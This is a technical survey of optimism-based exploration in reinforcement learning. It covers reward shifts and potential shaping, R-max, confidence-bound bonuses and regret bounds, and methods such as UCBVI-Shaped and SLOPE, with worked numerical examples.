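Subtracting a constant from every reward can act as optimistic initialization. In a task that never ends, adding $b$ to each reward is the same as shaping with a constant potential of $\Phi=-b/(1-\gamma)$, because $\gamma\Phi-\Phi$ then equals $b$ on every step. By Wiewiora's equivalence, a learner whose value table starts at zero behaves as if it had kept the original rewards and started its table at $-b/(1-\gamma)$. A negative shift therefore makes the starting values optimistic, while a positive shift makes them pessimistic. With $\gamma=0.99$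 and rewards of at most 1, subtracting 1 from every reward is equivalent to starting the table at 100, the highest return possible.

*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) extends this to neural networks. It recommends a negative reward shift for an agent that has to explore, and a positive one for an agent that learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't check an attractive guess by trying it.

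Sun and colleagues also say that shifting the reward by a constant $b$ does not change the optimal policy. Their formula adds $b/(1-\gamma)$ to the value of every action, which assumes that the agent keeps collecting $b$ forever, whatever it does. In a task that can end, the agent's actions affect how many times it collects $b$, so the shift can change the optimal policy.

Suppose the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. The agent can walk to a goal and receive a reward of 1 on the fifth step, or jump into a pit, which ends the attempt on the first step with no reward.

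| Reward | Return from the goal | Return from the pit | Goal's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.656 | 0 | 0.656 |
| 0.5 subtracted from every step | −1.39 | −0.5 | −0.89 |
| Constant potential of 5, zero at the end | −4.34 | −5 | 0.656 |

After the shift, the agent receives a penalty of 0.5 five times if it walks to the goal but only once if it jumps, so jumping is the best policy. Jumping becomes best when the penalty passes about 0.21 per step. A positive shift can have the opposite effect. If the agent can also stand still, adding more than about 0.11 per step makes it better never to finish.

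The last row of the table fixes this with the terminal-state rule from the proofs about potentials. A constant potential of 5 gives a shaping reward of $0.9\times5-5=-0.5$ on every ordinary step, the same as the shift. The final step gives $0-5=-5$, which is the discounted sum of $-0.5$ on that step and every later step forever, so ending early no longer avoids any of the penalty. The potential also makes the learner behave as if its value table had started at 5, so it still explores.

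Koenig and Simmons avoided the problem by assuming that every state can be reached from every other, which rules out traps. Koenig and Liu (2002) drop this assumption in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*. Their examples of traps are staircases for indoor robots and steep slopes for outdoor ones. They prove that penalizing every action, without discounting, guarantees that the best plan reaches the goal from the start if any plan can. With discounting, neither the action-penalty nor the goal-reward representation guarantees this.

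Suppose, for example, that a safe route reaches the goal in five steps, while a shortcut reaches it in one step with probability 0.7 but otherwise leaves the robot stuck forever. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a reward of 1 at the goal, the safe route is worth 0.656 and the shortcut 0.7. With a penalty of 1 per step instead, the total discounted penalty is 4.10 for the safe route and, on average, $0.7\times1+0.3\times10=3.7$ for the shortcut, so the shortcut is better under both schemes. Without discounting, a stuck robot accumulates penalties forever, so the shortcut's expected penalty is infinite and the safe route is better.

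### R-max, step by step

R-max, which dates from 2002, builds optimism into its model of the environment. In *Learning to Coordinate Efficiently*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2003) describe their algorithm roughly as follows.

1. Build a model of the task that contains all the real states and one fictitious state. In this first model every action in every state leads to the fictitious state, where the agent would earn the maximum reward $R_{\max}$ on every step for ever. Mark every state-action pair as unknown.
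2. Compute the best policy for the model and follow it.
3. After each real step, record the reward and the next state.
4. When a pair has enough records, mark it as known. Replace its imaginary transition with the frequencies the agent has observed, replace its imaginary reward with the real one, and go back to the second step with the new model.

The agent always takes the best action according to its model, and the model assigns unknown state-action pairs the highest possible value, so the agent explores without a separate exploration rule. The planner finds routes to these pairs, so an unknown pair several steps away can determine what the agent does now.

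The returning corridor is deterministic, so R-max needs to record the outcome of each state-action pair only once. Even if it breaks every tie in favour of "left", it tries "left" only once in each cell and then walks straight back to the nearest unknown pair, so it crosses ten cells in 65 steps. The Q-learner with action penalties needed 90 steps because it had to learn repeatedly that the way back was long.

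Where outcomes are random, one record is not enough. The published rule requires

$$K_1 = \max\left(\left\lceil\frac{4NTR_{\max}}{\varepsilon}\right\rceil^3,\ \left\lceil -6\ln^3\frac{\delta}{6Nk^2}\right\rceil\right)+1$$

records of each pair. Here $N$ is the number of states, $k$ the number of actions, $\varepsilon$ the shortfall in reward that we are willing to accept, and $\delta$ the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. $T$ is the mixing time: roughly, how many steps a good policy needs before its average reward is close to its long-run average. With 10 states, $T=10$, a maximum reward of 1 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula gives about 64 billion records per pair. It is what the proof needs in the worst case, and nobody would use it as a setting.

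### Why every stretch either earns or teaches

Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, explain that R-max works because in each iteration it either achieves a near-optimal reward or, with high probability, learns an unknown transition. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, use this argument in a general proof for discounted tasks.

The proofs compare the real task with an imaginary one in which known pairs work as they do in the real task and unknown pairs lead to the fictitious state. The agent's model is close to this imaginary task on known pairs, because the agent has enough records of them. The imaginary task is also at least as rewarding as the real one, because it differs only in replacing some pairs with something better.

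Now let the agent follow its plan for $H$ steps, where $H$ is long enough that discounting makes the rest negligible. As long as it meets no unknown pair, the real task and the imaginary one are the same, so the agent earns what its plan promised. Let $W$ be the event that it does meet one, and $V_{\max}$ the largest value that any state could have. Then

$$\text{real value} \ \ge\ V^*(s) - 3\varepsilon - 2V_{\max}\Pr(W)$$

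One $\varepsilon$ covers the rewards after step $H$, another covers the model's inaccuracy, and the third covers the possibility that the estimates are slightly less than optimistic.

If $\Pr(W)$ is below $\varepsilon/(2V_{\max})$, the agent is within $4\varepsilon$ of the best possible value. Otherwise, the agent may be doing badly, but it has at least that probability of meeting an unknown pair within $H$ steps. The second case can't continue indefinitely, because each pair becomes known after $m$ visits. With $\gamma=0.9$, rewards of at most 1 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, $H$ is about 46 and the threshold is a probability of 1 in 200.

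Strehl and colleagues count the number of steps at which the agent's policy is more than $\varepsilon$ worse than optimal, and they call this number the sample complexity. For R-max it is at most

$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{S^2A}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^6}\right)$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions and $\tilde O$ means that the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. It is the product of four quantities.

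| Quantity | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $SA$ | State-action pairs the agent may have to learn |
| $S/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4)$ | Visits before a pair is known |
| $1/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))$ | Stretches of $H$ steps the agent may need for one such visit |
| $1/(1-\gamma)$ | Length of a stretch |

The number of visits has a factor of $S$ because the agent estimates a separate probability for each possible next state. It grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$ because the error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples. The factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^4$ arises because values can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$, a small error in the model accumulates over about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, and the required number of samples grows with the square of each.

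For 10 states, 2 actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound is 200 billion steps before constants. Changing $\gamma$ to 0.99 multiplies it by a million. Strehl and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds can be too conservative for practical tasks, but the bounds do establish that the time is polynomial. Doubling the number of states multiplies the bound by about four, whereas adding one cell to the returning corridor doubles the time a random walk takes.

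Later algorithms have better exponents. *Directed Exploration in PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Oh and Iyengar, 2018) lists a variant called MoRmax with a bound of $SA/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^6)$. Delayed Q-learning, which keeps no map and changes an entry only after collecting $m$ samples for it, has a bound of $SA/(\varepsilon^4(1-\gamma)^8)$. With the figures above, its bound beats R-max's only when there are more than 1,000 states. Strehl and colleagues also prove that, under some simplifying assumptions about the learner, no algorithm that starts without prior knowledge can do better than order $SA/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case, whether or not it uses optimism.

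### From bandits to bonuses

R-max assumes that a state-action pair leads to the maximum reward forever until it has tried the pair enough times to consider it known. Methods based on upper confidence bounds use even a few samples, reducing their optimism about a pair gradually as they collect more data.

The idea comes from the bandit problem, a task with a single state and several actions that pay at random. After $t$ choices, the standard rule, UCB1, picks the action with the largest

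$$\hat\mu_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}}$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the average reward from action $a$ so far and $n_a$ is how often the agent has chosen it. The second term comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For rewards between 0 and 1, the probability that an average of $n$ samples is too low by more than $c$ is at most $e^{-2nc^2}$. Putting the bonus in for $c$ gives $t^{-4}$, so the sum is almost certainly at least the true mean.

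If an action looks best under this rule, either it is good or the agent has tried it too little to know. Suppose two actions give average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5. The agent takes the worse one about 880 times in 10,000 choices, and only about 2,500 times in a million. It loses an average of 0.1 each time, so its total loss, called regret, is about 88 after 10,000 choices and 250 after a million.

The bonus for a neglected action also rises slowly, because $t$ keeps growing while $n_a$ stays fixed. An action with ten trials has a bonus of 1.18 after 1,000 choices and 1.66 after a million, so the agent eventually tries it again.

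In an MDP, a bonus on the immediate choice is not enough, since the thing worth finding out about may be many steps away. Strehl and Littman's algorithm MBIE-EB therefore puts the bonus inside the equation for the Q-values:

$$Q(s,a) = \hat R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q(s',a') + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}$$

Here $\hat R$ and $\hat P$ are the observed averages and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. Solving the equation passes each bonus back to earlier states. A large bonus for "right" in cell 9 of the corridor raises the value of stepping right in cell 8, then in cell 7, and so on back to the mouth.

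Three later algorithms, designed for low regret, apply this idea in different ways. UCRL2 constructs the set of all models consistent with the data so far and follows the best policy for the most favourable one. UCBVI, which is for tasks made up of separate attempts (episodes) of $H$ steps each, adds a bonus at every step of its planning. Optimistic Q-learning keeps no model and adds the bonus to the target of each Q-learning update. Its learning rate gives more weight to recent updates because older ones relied on poorer estimates.

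How fast does such a bonus shrink? *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains an explicit formula. Without the terms that are specific to its own problem (deleting a user's data), the bonus after $n$ visits to a pair is

$$b(n) = (H+1)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(8SAHK/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $K$ is the number of episodes. Take 10 states, 2 actions, episodes of 10 steps, 1,000 episodes and $\delta=0.05$. The bonus is then about $32.3/\sqrt n$.

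| Visits | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | 32.3 | 10.2 | 3.2 | 1.02 | 0.32 |

No episode can return more than 10 if each reward is at most 1, so the algorithm caps its estimates at 10. As a result, the first ten visits to a pair don't change its estimate. The bonus doesn't fall below 1, the entire reward for success in the corridor, until visit 1,046. As with R-max, the proof requires far more repetition than learning a deterministic corridor does.

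### How small the regret can get

The proof for these bonuses works backwards from the end of an episode. After the last step there is no reward left to earn, so an estimate of zero is correct. Now suppose the estimates for one step are at least as high as the true values. At the step before, the estimate for a pair the agent has never visited is the maximum value $H$, which can't be too low. The estimate for a visited pair is an observed average plus a bonus large enough to cover the average's error. So the estimates for that step are also at least as high as the true values.

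Because the agent's value estimates are too high, its loss in an episode is at most the difference between the estimated and true values of its policy. That difference consists of bonuses. If the agent visits a state-action pair $n$ times, the pair's bonuses add up to about $H(1+1/\sqrt2+\dots+1/\sqrt n)$, or roughly $2H\sqrt n$. There are $SAH$ pairs, counting each step of the episode separately, and they share $HK$ visits. The total is largest when they share the visits equally, in which case it is on the order of $H^2\sqrt{SAK}=\sqrt{SAH^4K}$.

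A sharper bonus saves a factor of $\sqrt H$. The one in *Tighter Regret Bounds for Contextual Action-Set Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the form

$$c_1\sqrt{\frac{\text{variance}\times\ln(1/\delta')}{n}} + c_2\frac{H\ln(1/\delta')}{n}$$

where the variance is that of the next state's estimated value, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants, and $\delta'$ is a small failure probability. As *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, bounding the variance of each step separately by $H^2$ lets the total reach $H^3$ over an episode, which is too much for an optimal result. The variances are not independent of each other, though. Together they add up to the variance of the whole return, which is at most $H^2$. In a deterministic corridor the variance is zero, so only the $1/n$ term is left, and a hundred times as many visits reduce the bonus a hundredfold instead of tenfold.

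With bonuses like this the regret comes down to

$$\tilde O\big(\sqrt{SAH^3K}\big)$$

and no algorithm can improve on this in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors. According to the survey in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward* (2026), UCBVI reaches this rate, while the first version of optimistic Q-learning was worse by a factor of $\sqrt H$ and later refinements closed the gap. For discounted tasks that go on for $T$ steps without a break, *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time* (2023) gives the corresponding optimal rate as $\sqrt{SAT/(1-\gamma)^3}$. UCRL2 belongs to a setting without discounting or episodes, and its bound of order $DS\sqrt{AT}$ includes the diameter $D$, the time it takes to get between the two states that are furthest apart.

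These rates describe the long run. The bound for UCBVI also has a term $H^3S^2A$ that doesn't grow with $K$, and until $K$ exceeds about $S^3AH^3$ that term is the larger of the two. For the small task above, this takes 2 million episodes. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this the burn-in cost and removes it. The resulting bound, which *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also quotes, is

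$$\tilde O\big(\min\{\sqrt{SAH^3K},\ HK\}\big)$$

for every $K$. Since $HK$ is the most that anyone could lose in $K$ episodes, the bound says nothing useful until the square root is smaller, which happens after $SAH$ episodes, or 200 in the example. After 1,000 episodes the bound is 45% of the maximum loss, and after 100,000 it is 4.5%. To find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best takes about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, which is 20,000 here if we accept a shortfall of 1 out of a possible 10.

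Only the logarithmic factors are left to improve, and *Closing the Log Gap* (2026) addresses them. Exploring this fast does not require a bonus. In posterior sampling, the agent instead draws one model at random from those it considers plausible, weighted by their probability, and acts for an episode as if that model were true. Optimistic methods achieve the best possible leading rate of regret in the worst case, and *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that posterior sampling achieves the same leading rate when regret is averaged over the agent's initial beliefs.

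### A sudden switch or a gradual decline

If the threshold in R-max is 100 visits, an action that has failed 99 times in a row in a given state is valued as highly as one that has never been tried. After the hundredth failure, R-max drops the optimistic reward for that state-action pair and doesn't use the pair's later results. An upper confidence bound changes with every visit, and UCB1 never permanently rules out an action.

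With this switch, R-max has to solve its model again only when a pair becomes known, so most steps need almost no computation. R-max is also deterministic, which Brafman and Tennenholtz use to coordinate several agents that have a common reward. Each agent runs its own copy, and if they all list their joint actions in the same order, their models remain identical and they don't need to exchange messages.

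The drawback is that the agent spends time on actions it could already have dismissed. *The many faces of optimism* (Szita and Lőrincz, 2008) proposes a compromise that keeps R-max's fictitious state, which it calls the "Garden of Eden", but updates the model after every visit. Each state-action pair starts with one imaginary visit that led to the garden. After nine real visits, the garden's probability in the model is one in ten, and after 99 it is one in a hundred.

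The experiments compared the methods on two small tasks, using published results for the older algorithms. In *RiverSwim*, an agent swims against a current to reach a large reward. The total rewards over 5,000 steps were close: 3.01 million for R-max, 3.09 million for MBIE-EB and 3.20 million for the new algorithm. In *SixArms*, the agent chooses among six slot machines. The chance of winning ranges from certainty to 1 in 100, and some of the machines that rarely win have larger prizes. R-max collected 2.8 million, MBIE-EB 9.5 million and the new algorithm 10.0 million. The experimenters had tuned every algorithm, so a badly chosen threshold is unlikely to explain R-max's result.

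The same paper's guarantee requires the garden's reward to be far larger than is useful in practice. With $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and real rewards of at most 1, the formula gives more than 120,000. For the *RiverSwim* experiment, Szita and Lőrincz searched for a good value and chose 2,000, a fifth of the largest real reward in that task.

Neither R-max nor a count-based bonus changes the task permanently. R-max switches abruptly from imaginary rewards to real ones, and a count-based bonus shrinks toward zero as visits accumulate. A constant shift, such as a penalty of 0.5 per step, never goes away, so even a well-trained agent still jumps into the pit.

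### What the proofs take for granted

Every bound above grows with the number of states, and the lower bounds show that this is unavoidable without more knowledge of the task. A room with 20 light switches has about a million states. With one action per switch, the factor $S^2A$ alone is $2.2\times10^{13}$. If the states are camera images, the agent may never see the same one twice, so all its counts stay at one and everything remains unknown. Strehl and colleagues point out that the bound can shrink exponentially if the designer knows something about the task's structure, for instance that each switch affects only its own lamp. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2022) instead study an optimistic Q-learner that keeps a simplified summary of its situation. They prove that its learning time depends on the complexity of that summary and on how long it takes to evaluate the best policy the agent can represent.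 This guarantee is weaker because it compares the agent only with policies that it can represent.

The designer also has to know a ceiling on the rewards. If the ceiling is too low, an agent that has found a reward above it stops exploring, just as with pessimistic initial values. If it is too high, exploration takes longer. The bound for R-max contains the cube of the largest possible value, so doubling that value multiplies the bound by eight. Halpern and colleagues prove that a modified R-max can work without knowing the ceiling, or even the number of states and actions.

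Halpern and colleagues mainly study a harder problem, in which the agent doesn't know which actions exist. For example, a humanoid robot with more than 20 joints has a huge number of possible movement sequences, most of them useless. Optimism can make an untried action attractive only if the agent knows about that action. Halpern and colleagues show that no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal behaviour if the probability of discovering new actions is too low.

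Outside a simulator, the assumption that matters most is that the agent can try everything and carry on. Brafman and Tennenholtz restrict their guarantee to tasks in which every state remains reachable from every other, whatever fixed policy the agent follows. They explain that otherwise early choices can have irreversible consequences, and nobody can expect an agent that knows nothing to make them correctly.

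Strehl and colleagues do not need this restriction because their sample complexity compares the agent at each step with the best it could do from its current state. If a robot breaks by falling down a staircase, all its later actions are worth zero and therefore equally optimal. So the fall counts as only one mistake, even though the robot can never earn reward again.

Optimism also makes the agent more likely to fall. An untried step over the edge has the highest estimated value, so the agent will take it unless another action looks equally good. When each episode starts afresh, the agent survives the fall and learns from it, but slowly. With the bonus from the ten-state example, it would have to step over the edge eleven times before it lowered its estimate of that action's value.

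## Proofs and tests of the two methods combined

A single shaping potential can both guide the agent towards the goal and keep it from settling too early, as long as it is at least the optimal value $V^*$ in every state. By Wiewiora's equivalence, such a potential gives a Q-learner optimistic initial values. If the potential is also lower in unpromising states, the agent spends less time there. Most practical knowledge falls between two extremes: a constant potential at the maximum possible return, which is optimistic but gives no guidance, and $V^*$ itself, which leaves nothing to explore.

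### Admissible potentials in R-max

*Potential-Based Shaping in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov, 2008) redefined shaping for agents that build a model of their task. Plain R-max values every unknown state-action pair at the highest possible return, however far it is from anything useful. A simple way to use a potential is to value an unknown pair in state $s$ at $\Phi(s)$ instead. Adding the shaping reward to every transition in the model, including the imaginary ones, would leave the agent's plan unchanged, because the invariance theorem applies to the model as well as to the real task.

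Grzes and Kudenko (2009), in *Learning Shaping Rewards in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, state the condition that Asmuth and colleagues proved sufficient. R-max keeps its polynomial bound on the number of poor steps if

$$\Phi(s) \ge \max_a Q^*(s,a)$$

in every state. Such a potential is admissible, a term from route-finding. A search program that never overestimates the remaining distance can skip detours without missing the shortest route. Here the estimate is of value, not distance, so it must never be too low.

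The guarantee still holds because the proof for R-max relies on the agent's imaginary task being at least as rewarding as the real one, and an admissible potential ensures this. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

Suppose a robot starts each attempt in a hall. A door on the right leads to a goal five steps away, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. A door on the left leads to a wing of offices. With $\gamma=0.9$, going right is worth $0.9^4=0.656$. The robot has found the goal and has opened the left door once, but has not tried any actions inside the first office.

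| Value of untried actions in the first office | Value of the left door | What the robot does next |
|---|---|---|
| 1, the ceiling | 0.9 | Explores the offices |
| 0.590, for a goal six steps away on the floor plan | 0.531 | Returns to the goal |

With the ceiling, the robot keeps exploring until it knows every action it can reach in three steps or fewer. If each office has two doors leading further in, that means 14 doors in seven offices. With the floor plan, it tries none of these doors.

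Now suppose that the floor plan is out of date and there is a second goal just behind the left door. That door is really worth 0.9, but the robot still values it at 0.531, so it goes right forever and loses 0.244 per attempt. The invariance theorem doesn't help, because the robot never tries the action whose value it has wrong. A potential that is too low doesn't always cause this. If the potential were 0.8, the robot would value the left door at 0.72 and would still try it. A potential that is too high only wastes time, for instance if the plan shows a doorway that has since been bricked up.

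Designers can often deliberately overestimate the potential. Grzes and Kudenko compute it under a "free space assumption", which ignores walls and supposes that every action has its intended effect. This makes the goal look at least as close as it is, unless a slip can carry the agent somewhere better than it intended to go. The designer has to know what each action is meant to do and where the rewards are, but not where the obstacles are. Grzes and Kudenko's program also revises the potential as the agent runs into walls. They acknowledge a small risk that this makes the potential inadmissible, so the program adds some free-space transitions back once the agent stops finding new pairs.

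### An optimistic envelope around a neural network

R-max needs a table of counts, which is useless when the agent never sees exactly the same state twice. Lobel, Gottesman and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Initialization for Exploration in Continuous Control*, keep the optimism outside the neural network, so that updates to the network can't erase it. They combine the network's estimate $Q$ with an upper limit $Q_{\max}$:

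$$Q^+(s,a) = \kappa\,Q(s,a) + (1-\kappa)\,Q_{\max}(s,a), \qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{1+(d/d_0)^2}$$

Here $d$ is the distance from this state-action pair to the nearest one the agent has experienced, and $d_0$ sets the scale. At $d = 0$ the agent uses only the learned estimate. At $d = d_0$ it gives the learned estimate and the upper limit equal weight, and at $d = 3d_0$ it gives the upper limit 90% of the weight.

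The limit can be uniform or include a hint. In MountainCar, Lobel and colleagues set it to the value of driving straight to the goal at top speed. The car can't do better than that, so the limit is never too low, even though the car must first back away from the goal. They allowed 80 steps per attempt and ran each version ten times. The agent learned faster with the hint than with a uniform limit. When they reversed the hint, so that the limit was higher further from the goal, the agent learned more slowly but still found the goal in all ten runs.

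They also tried a potential-based reward that contained roughly the same information as the helpful hint. With this reward, the agent reached the goal within the allotted time in only three of ten runs. In the other seven, it kept driving right and never gathered the momentum it needed. The envelope steered the agent in the same direction but, unlike the potential-based reward, also kept untried actions attractive.

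The method also worked without a hint. In a maze that takes about 25 steps to solve, it reached the goal nearly 300 attempts sooner than the only other method to succeed within 2,000 attempts. But it needs a sensible measure of distance between situations, which positions and speeds provide but camera images don't provide directly. Lobel and colleagues also had to search for a good value of $d_0$ for each task.

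### Why shaping can beat a pure bonus

*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2022) tries to explain why practitioners mostly write shaped rewards and leave out exploration bonuses, even though in theory an agent needs bonuses or something similar to learn in a reasonable time. The paper argues that even the best general exploration method must, in the worst case, visit every state at least once, while a designer who knows roughly where the goal is can spare the agent most of those visits.

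They suppose that the designer supplies a value $\tilde V(s)$ for each state and a factor $\beta\ge1$ such that

$$V^*(s) \le \beta\tilde V(s)$$

The shaping values $\tilde V$ may be too low, as long as $\beta\tilde V$ is high enough to be admissible. Their algorithm, UCBVI-Shaped, uses these values to change UCBVI in two ways.

The first change is to the size of the bonus. Ordinary UCBVI scales its bonus to the largest return that any episode could have, while UCBVI-Shaped scales it to $\beta\tilde V$ in the states that the action leads to. If an episode could return 10 but $\beta\tilde V$ is only 1.5 there, the bonus is smaller by a factor of 6.7. Because a bonus shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, it reaches a given size after about 44 times fewer visits. (The constants in the proof are large, though. With ten states, two actions, shaping values of 1, $\beta=1.5$ and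 a 5% chance of failure, the bonus stays above 1 for about 4,400 visits.)

The second change limits the estimated value of each state to $\beta\tilde V(s)$. Suppose an action leads to states whose limits are so low that

$$r(s,a) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde V(s')\big] < V^*(s)$$

The action can't be optimal. As the agent tries it, the bonus shrinks and the estimate falls towards the left-hand side. The best action's estimate stays at or above $V^*(s)$, so the agent eventually stops choosing the bad one. It also no longer visits any state that it can reach only through such actions, even if it has never explored most of them.

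How much this saves depends on $\beta$. Suppose an agent has 20 steps, starts in the middle of a long corridor, and earns 1 for each step it spends at a goal five cells to the right. Going straight there earns 15. After one step left, the agent is six cells from the goal with 19 steps remaining, so it can earn at most 13. If $\beta=1.1$, the limit for that cell is at most 14.3, which is below 15, so the agent can rule out the whole left side after testing its first cell. If $\beta=1.5$, the limit could be 19.5, and in the worst case the agent can rule out only the sixth cell to the left and those beyond it.

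The regret over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps is at most

$$\tilde O\left(H\beta\tilde V_{\max}\sqrt{S'AK} + \frac{\beta^2\tilde V_{\max}^2\sqrt{HB}}{\Delta}\min\left\{\sqrt{SA},\ \frac{\beta\tilde V_{\max}\sqrt{HB}}{\Delta}\right\}\right)$$

where $\Delta$ is the margin by which the test above rules an action out, $B$ is the number of ruled-out actions on the border of the useless region, and $S'$ is the number of states outside that region. The first term grows with $\sqrt K$ and depends on $S'$ rather than on all $S$ states. The second term is the cost of testing the border, and it grows only logarithmically with $K$. The agent tests each border action on the order of $(\beta\tilde V_{\max}/\Delta)^2$ times. With $\beta=1.1$ in the corridor, this is about 560 times, before constants.

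Gupta and colleagues compare this with a textbook bound for UCBVI, which has $H^2$ where theirs has $H\beta\tilde V_{\max}$. The sharpest bounds without shaping have only $H$ there, if we count the same cell at two different steps as two states, as this analysis does. The proof explains how shaping can reduce the exploration needed, but its leading term is smaller than in those sharpest bounds only if shaping removes all but a fraction $1/(\beta\tilde V_{\max})^2$ of the states.

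They tested the algorithm in three small mazes, with $\beta$ at 1.5 and 1.9. Using both the limit and the rescaled bonus generally gave the lowest regret, followed by the limit alone, and then by the rescaled bonus alone and plain UCBVI. The gain was much larger in a corridor with a long useless half than in one where all exploration led towards the goal. Looser shaping did little harm in an open grid but slowed learning considerably in the corridors.

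In the experiments, $\tilde V$ was the true optimal values multiplied by random factors. The tests therefore measure how much good knowledge helps, but not how hard it is to obtain. If the chosen $\beta$ is too small, the limit can fall below the true value and the agent may permanently discard the best action, as in the office example. An extended version chooses $\beta$ during training from a list of candidates. It did about as well as the version given $\beta$ in advance, except when the shaping values were poor.

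The puzzle is only partly solved, because UCBVI-Shaped still depends on counts and bonuses. Its guarantee doesn't cover practitioners who write a shaped reward and use no bonus. Their shaped rewards usually aren't based on a potential either, since Gupta and colleagues say potential-based shaping is rare in practice.

### SLOPE

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SLOPE*, avoid asking a designer for values by taking the potential from the agent's own estimates. Their agents control robot arms from camera images. Such an agent learns a model of its task and plans by imagining short sequences of actions, three steps long in the simulations. With a sparse reward, the model correctly predicts zero almost everywhere, so all the imagined sequences look equally good. SLOPE trains the reward model on shaped rewards instead, with

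$$\Phi(s) = \eta\max_a Q_{\text{target}}(s,a)$$

where $Q_{\text{target}}$ is a slowly updated copy of the agent's value network and $\eta$ is normally 1. Once the agent has seen some successes, the potential rises along the way to them.

SLOPE makes its estimates optimistic by giving an error a weight of 0.55 when the estimate is below its training target and 0.45 when it is above. Suppose one attempt in ten succeeds from some state and success is worth 1. Equal weights would give an estimate of 0.10, while SLOPE's weights give $0.055/(0.055+0.405)$, or about 0.12.

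The result is not admissible in the sense that R-max requires, although Li and colleagues describe it as a high-confidence upper bound. Before the first success, every target is zero, so unequal weights have no effect. The value network also learns from the shaped reward, which lowers true values by $\Phi$. If learning settled with $\eta=1$ and equal weights, $\Phi$ would equal $V^*-\Phi$, so the potential would be half the true value. Unlike a count-based bonus, the optimism does not fade with experience. In the example above, an agent choosing between the one-in-ten gamble and a certain 0.11 would prefer the gamble no matter how much data it had.

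The paper guarantees that the set of optimal policies stays unchanged if the potential is frozen at any point in training. This follows from the invariance theorem, but it doesn't establish that the agent reaches an optimal policy while the potential keeps changing. The main implementation also departs from the theorem. To avoid inflated rewards, it uses the average of several value networks for $\Phi(s)$ but their minimum for $\Phi(s')$, so the potential added on entering a state no longer cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it. If the average for a state is 0.5 and the minimum is 0.4, the agent loses 0.1 (before discounting) each time it passes through. This penalizes entering states where the networks disagree, which are often unfamiliar, and can change which policy is best.

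SLOPE did well in experiments on more than 30 tasks, including 20 simulated manipulation tasks with five runs each. On the manipulation tasks from the ManiSkill3 benchmark, its average success rate was 92%. MoDem, a similar method with the same demonstrations but no shaping, reached 55%, and DEMO³, which gives extra rewards for stages defined by a person, reached 74%. Li and colleagues also trained a real robot arm for about an hour per task and tested each result 20 times.

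| Method | Press button | Push cube | Grasp cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC (standard learner without a model) | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| MoDem | 65% | 15% | 35% |
| DEMO³ | 100% | 15% | 20% |
| SLOPE | 100% | 65% | 65% |

On the last task, 65% is 13 successes in 20 trials and 35% is seven in 20, so the exact margin is uncertain. A person also watched the training, judged success and took over when the robot was going wrong. With SLOPE, the person was in control for 7% to 21% of the time.

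Li and colleagues tested potential shaping and optimism separately and together on two simulated tasks, picking up an object and inserting a peg. Shaping alone performed substantially better than MoDem and reached a higher final success rate than optimism alone. Adding optimism to shaping raised the final success rate on the peg task, but mainly sped up learning on the other. Optimism weights well above 0.55 reduced performance. On the peg task, SLOPE succeeded about 90% of the time, while three standard exploration bonuses did worse than no bonus at all. Li and colleagues suggest that the bonuses drew the agent towards unfamiliar movements unrelated to inserting a peg.

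SLOPE needs no hand-written potential, but most of these results depend on demonstrations. Each simulated task used 5 to 100 demonstrations from an agent trained with dense rewards and access to the full state, so someone had already done the reward design that SLOPE is supposed to make unnecessary. On the real robot, people recorded one demonstration for each of the two easier tasks and ten for grasping. Without demonstrations, SLOPE still improved on its base methods, including in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but the gains varied and some were modest.

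### Learning the hint from scratch

Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2022), in *Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Rewards*, present ExploRS, a method that uses no expert knowledge or demonstrations. It trains the agent on the sum of the task reward, a learned reward, and a bonus that shrinks with each visit to a state. ExploRS adjusts the learned reward to favour actions that have led to higher task reward than usual. It can't do this until the agent has received some task reward, so the agent relies on the bonus to reach its first success.

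A proof for a simplified learner shows how much each part contributes. The learner is on a chain of cells, with the goal $n_1$ cells to the right of the start and $n_2$ useless cells to the left. The last column of the table uses $n_1=20$ and $n_2=40$.

| Added reward | Steps to learn the best policy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | At least $2^{n_1-1}$ on average | 524,288 |
| Learned reward only | At least $2^{n_1-1}$ on average | 524,288 |
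| Bonus only | $n_1(n_1+n_2+2)$ | 1,240 |
| Both | At most $n_1+n_2+2$ | 62 |

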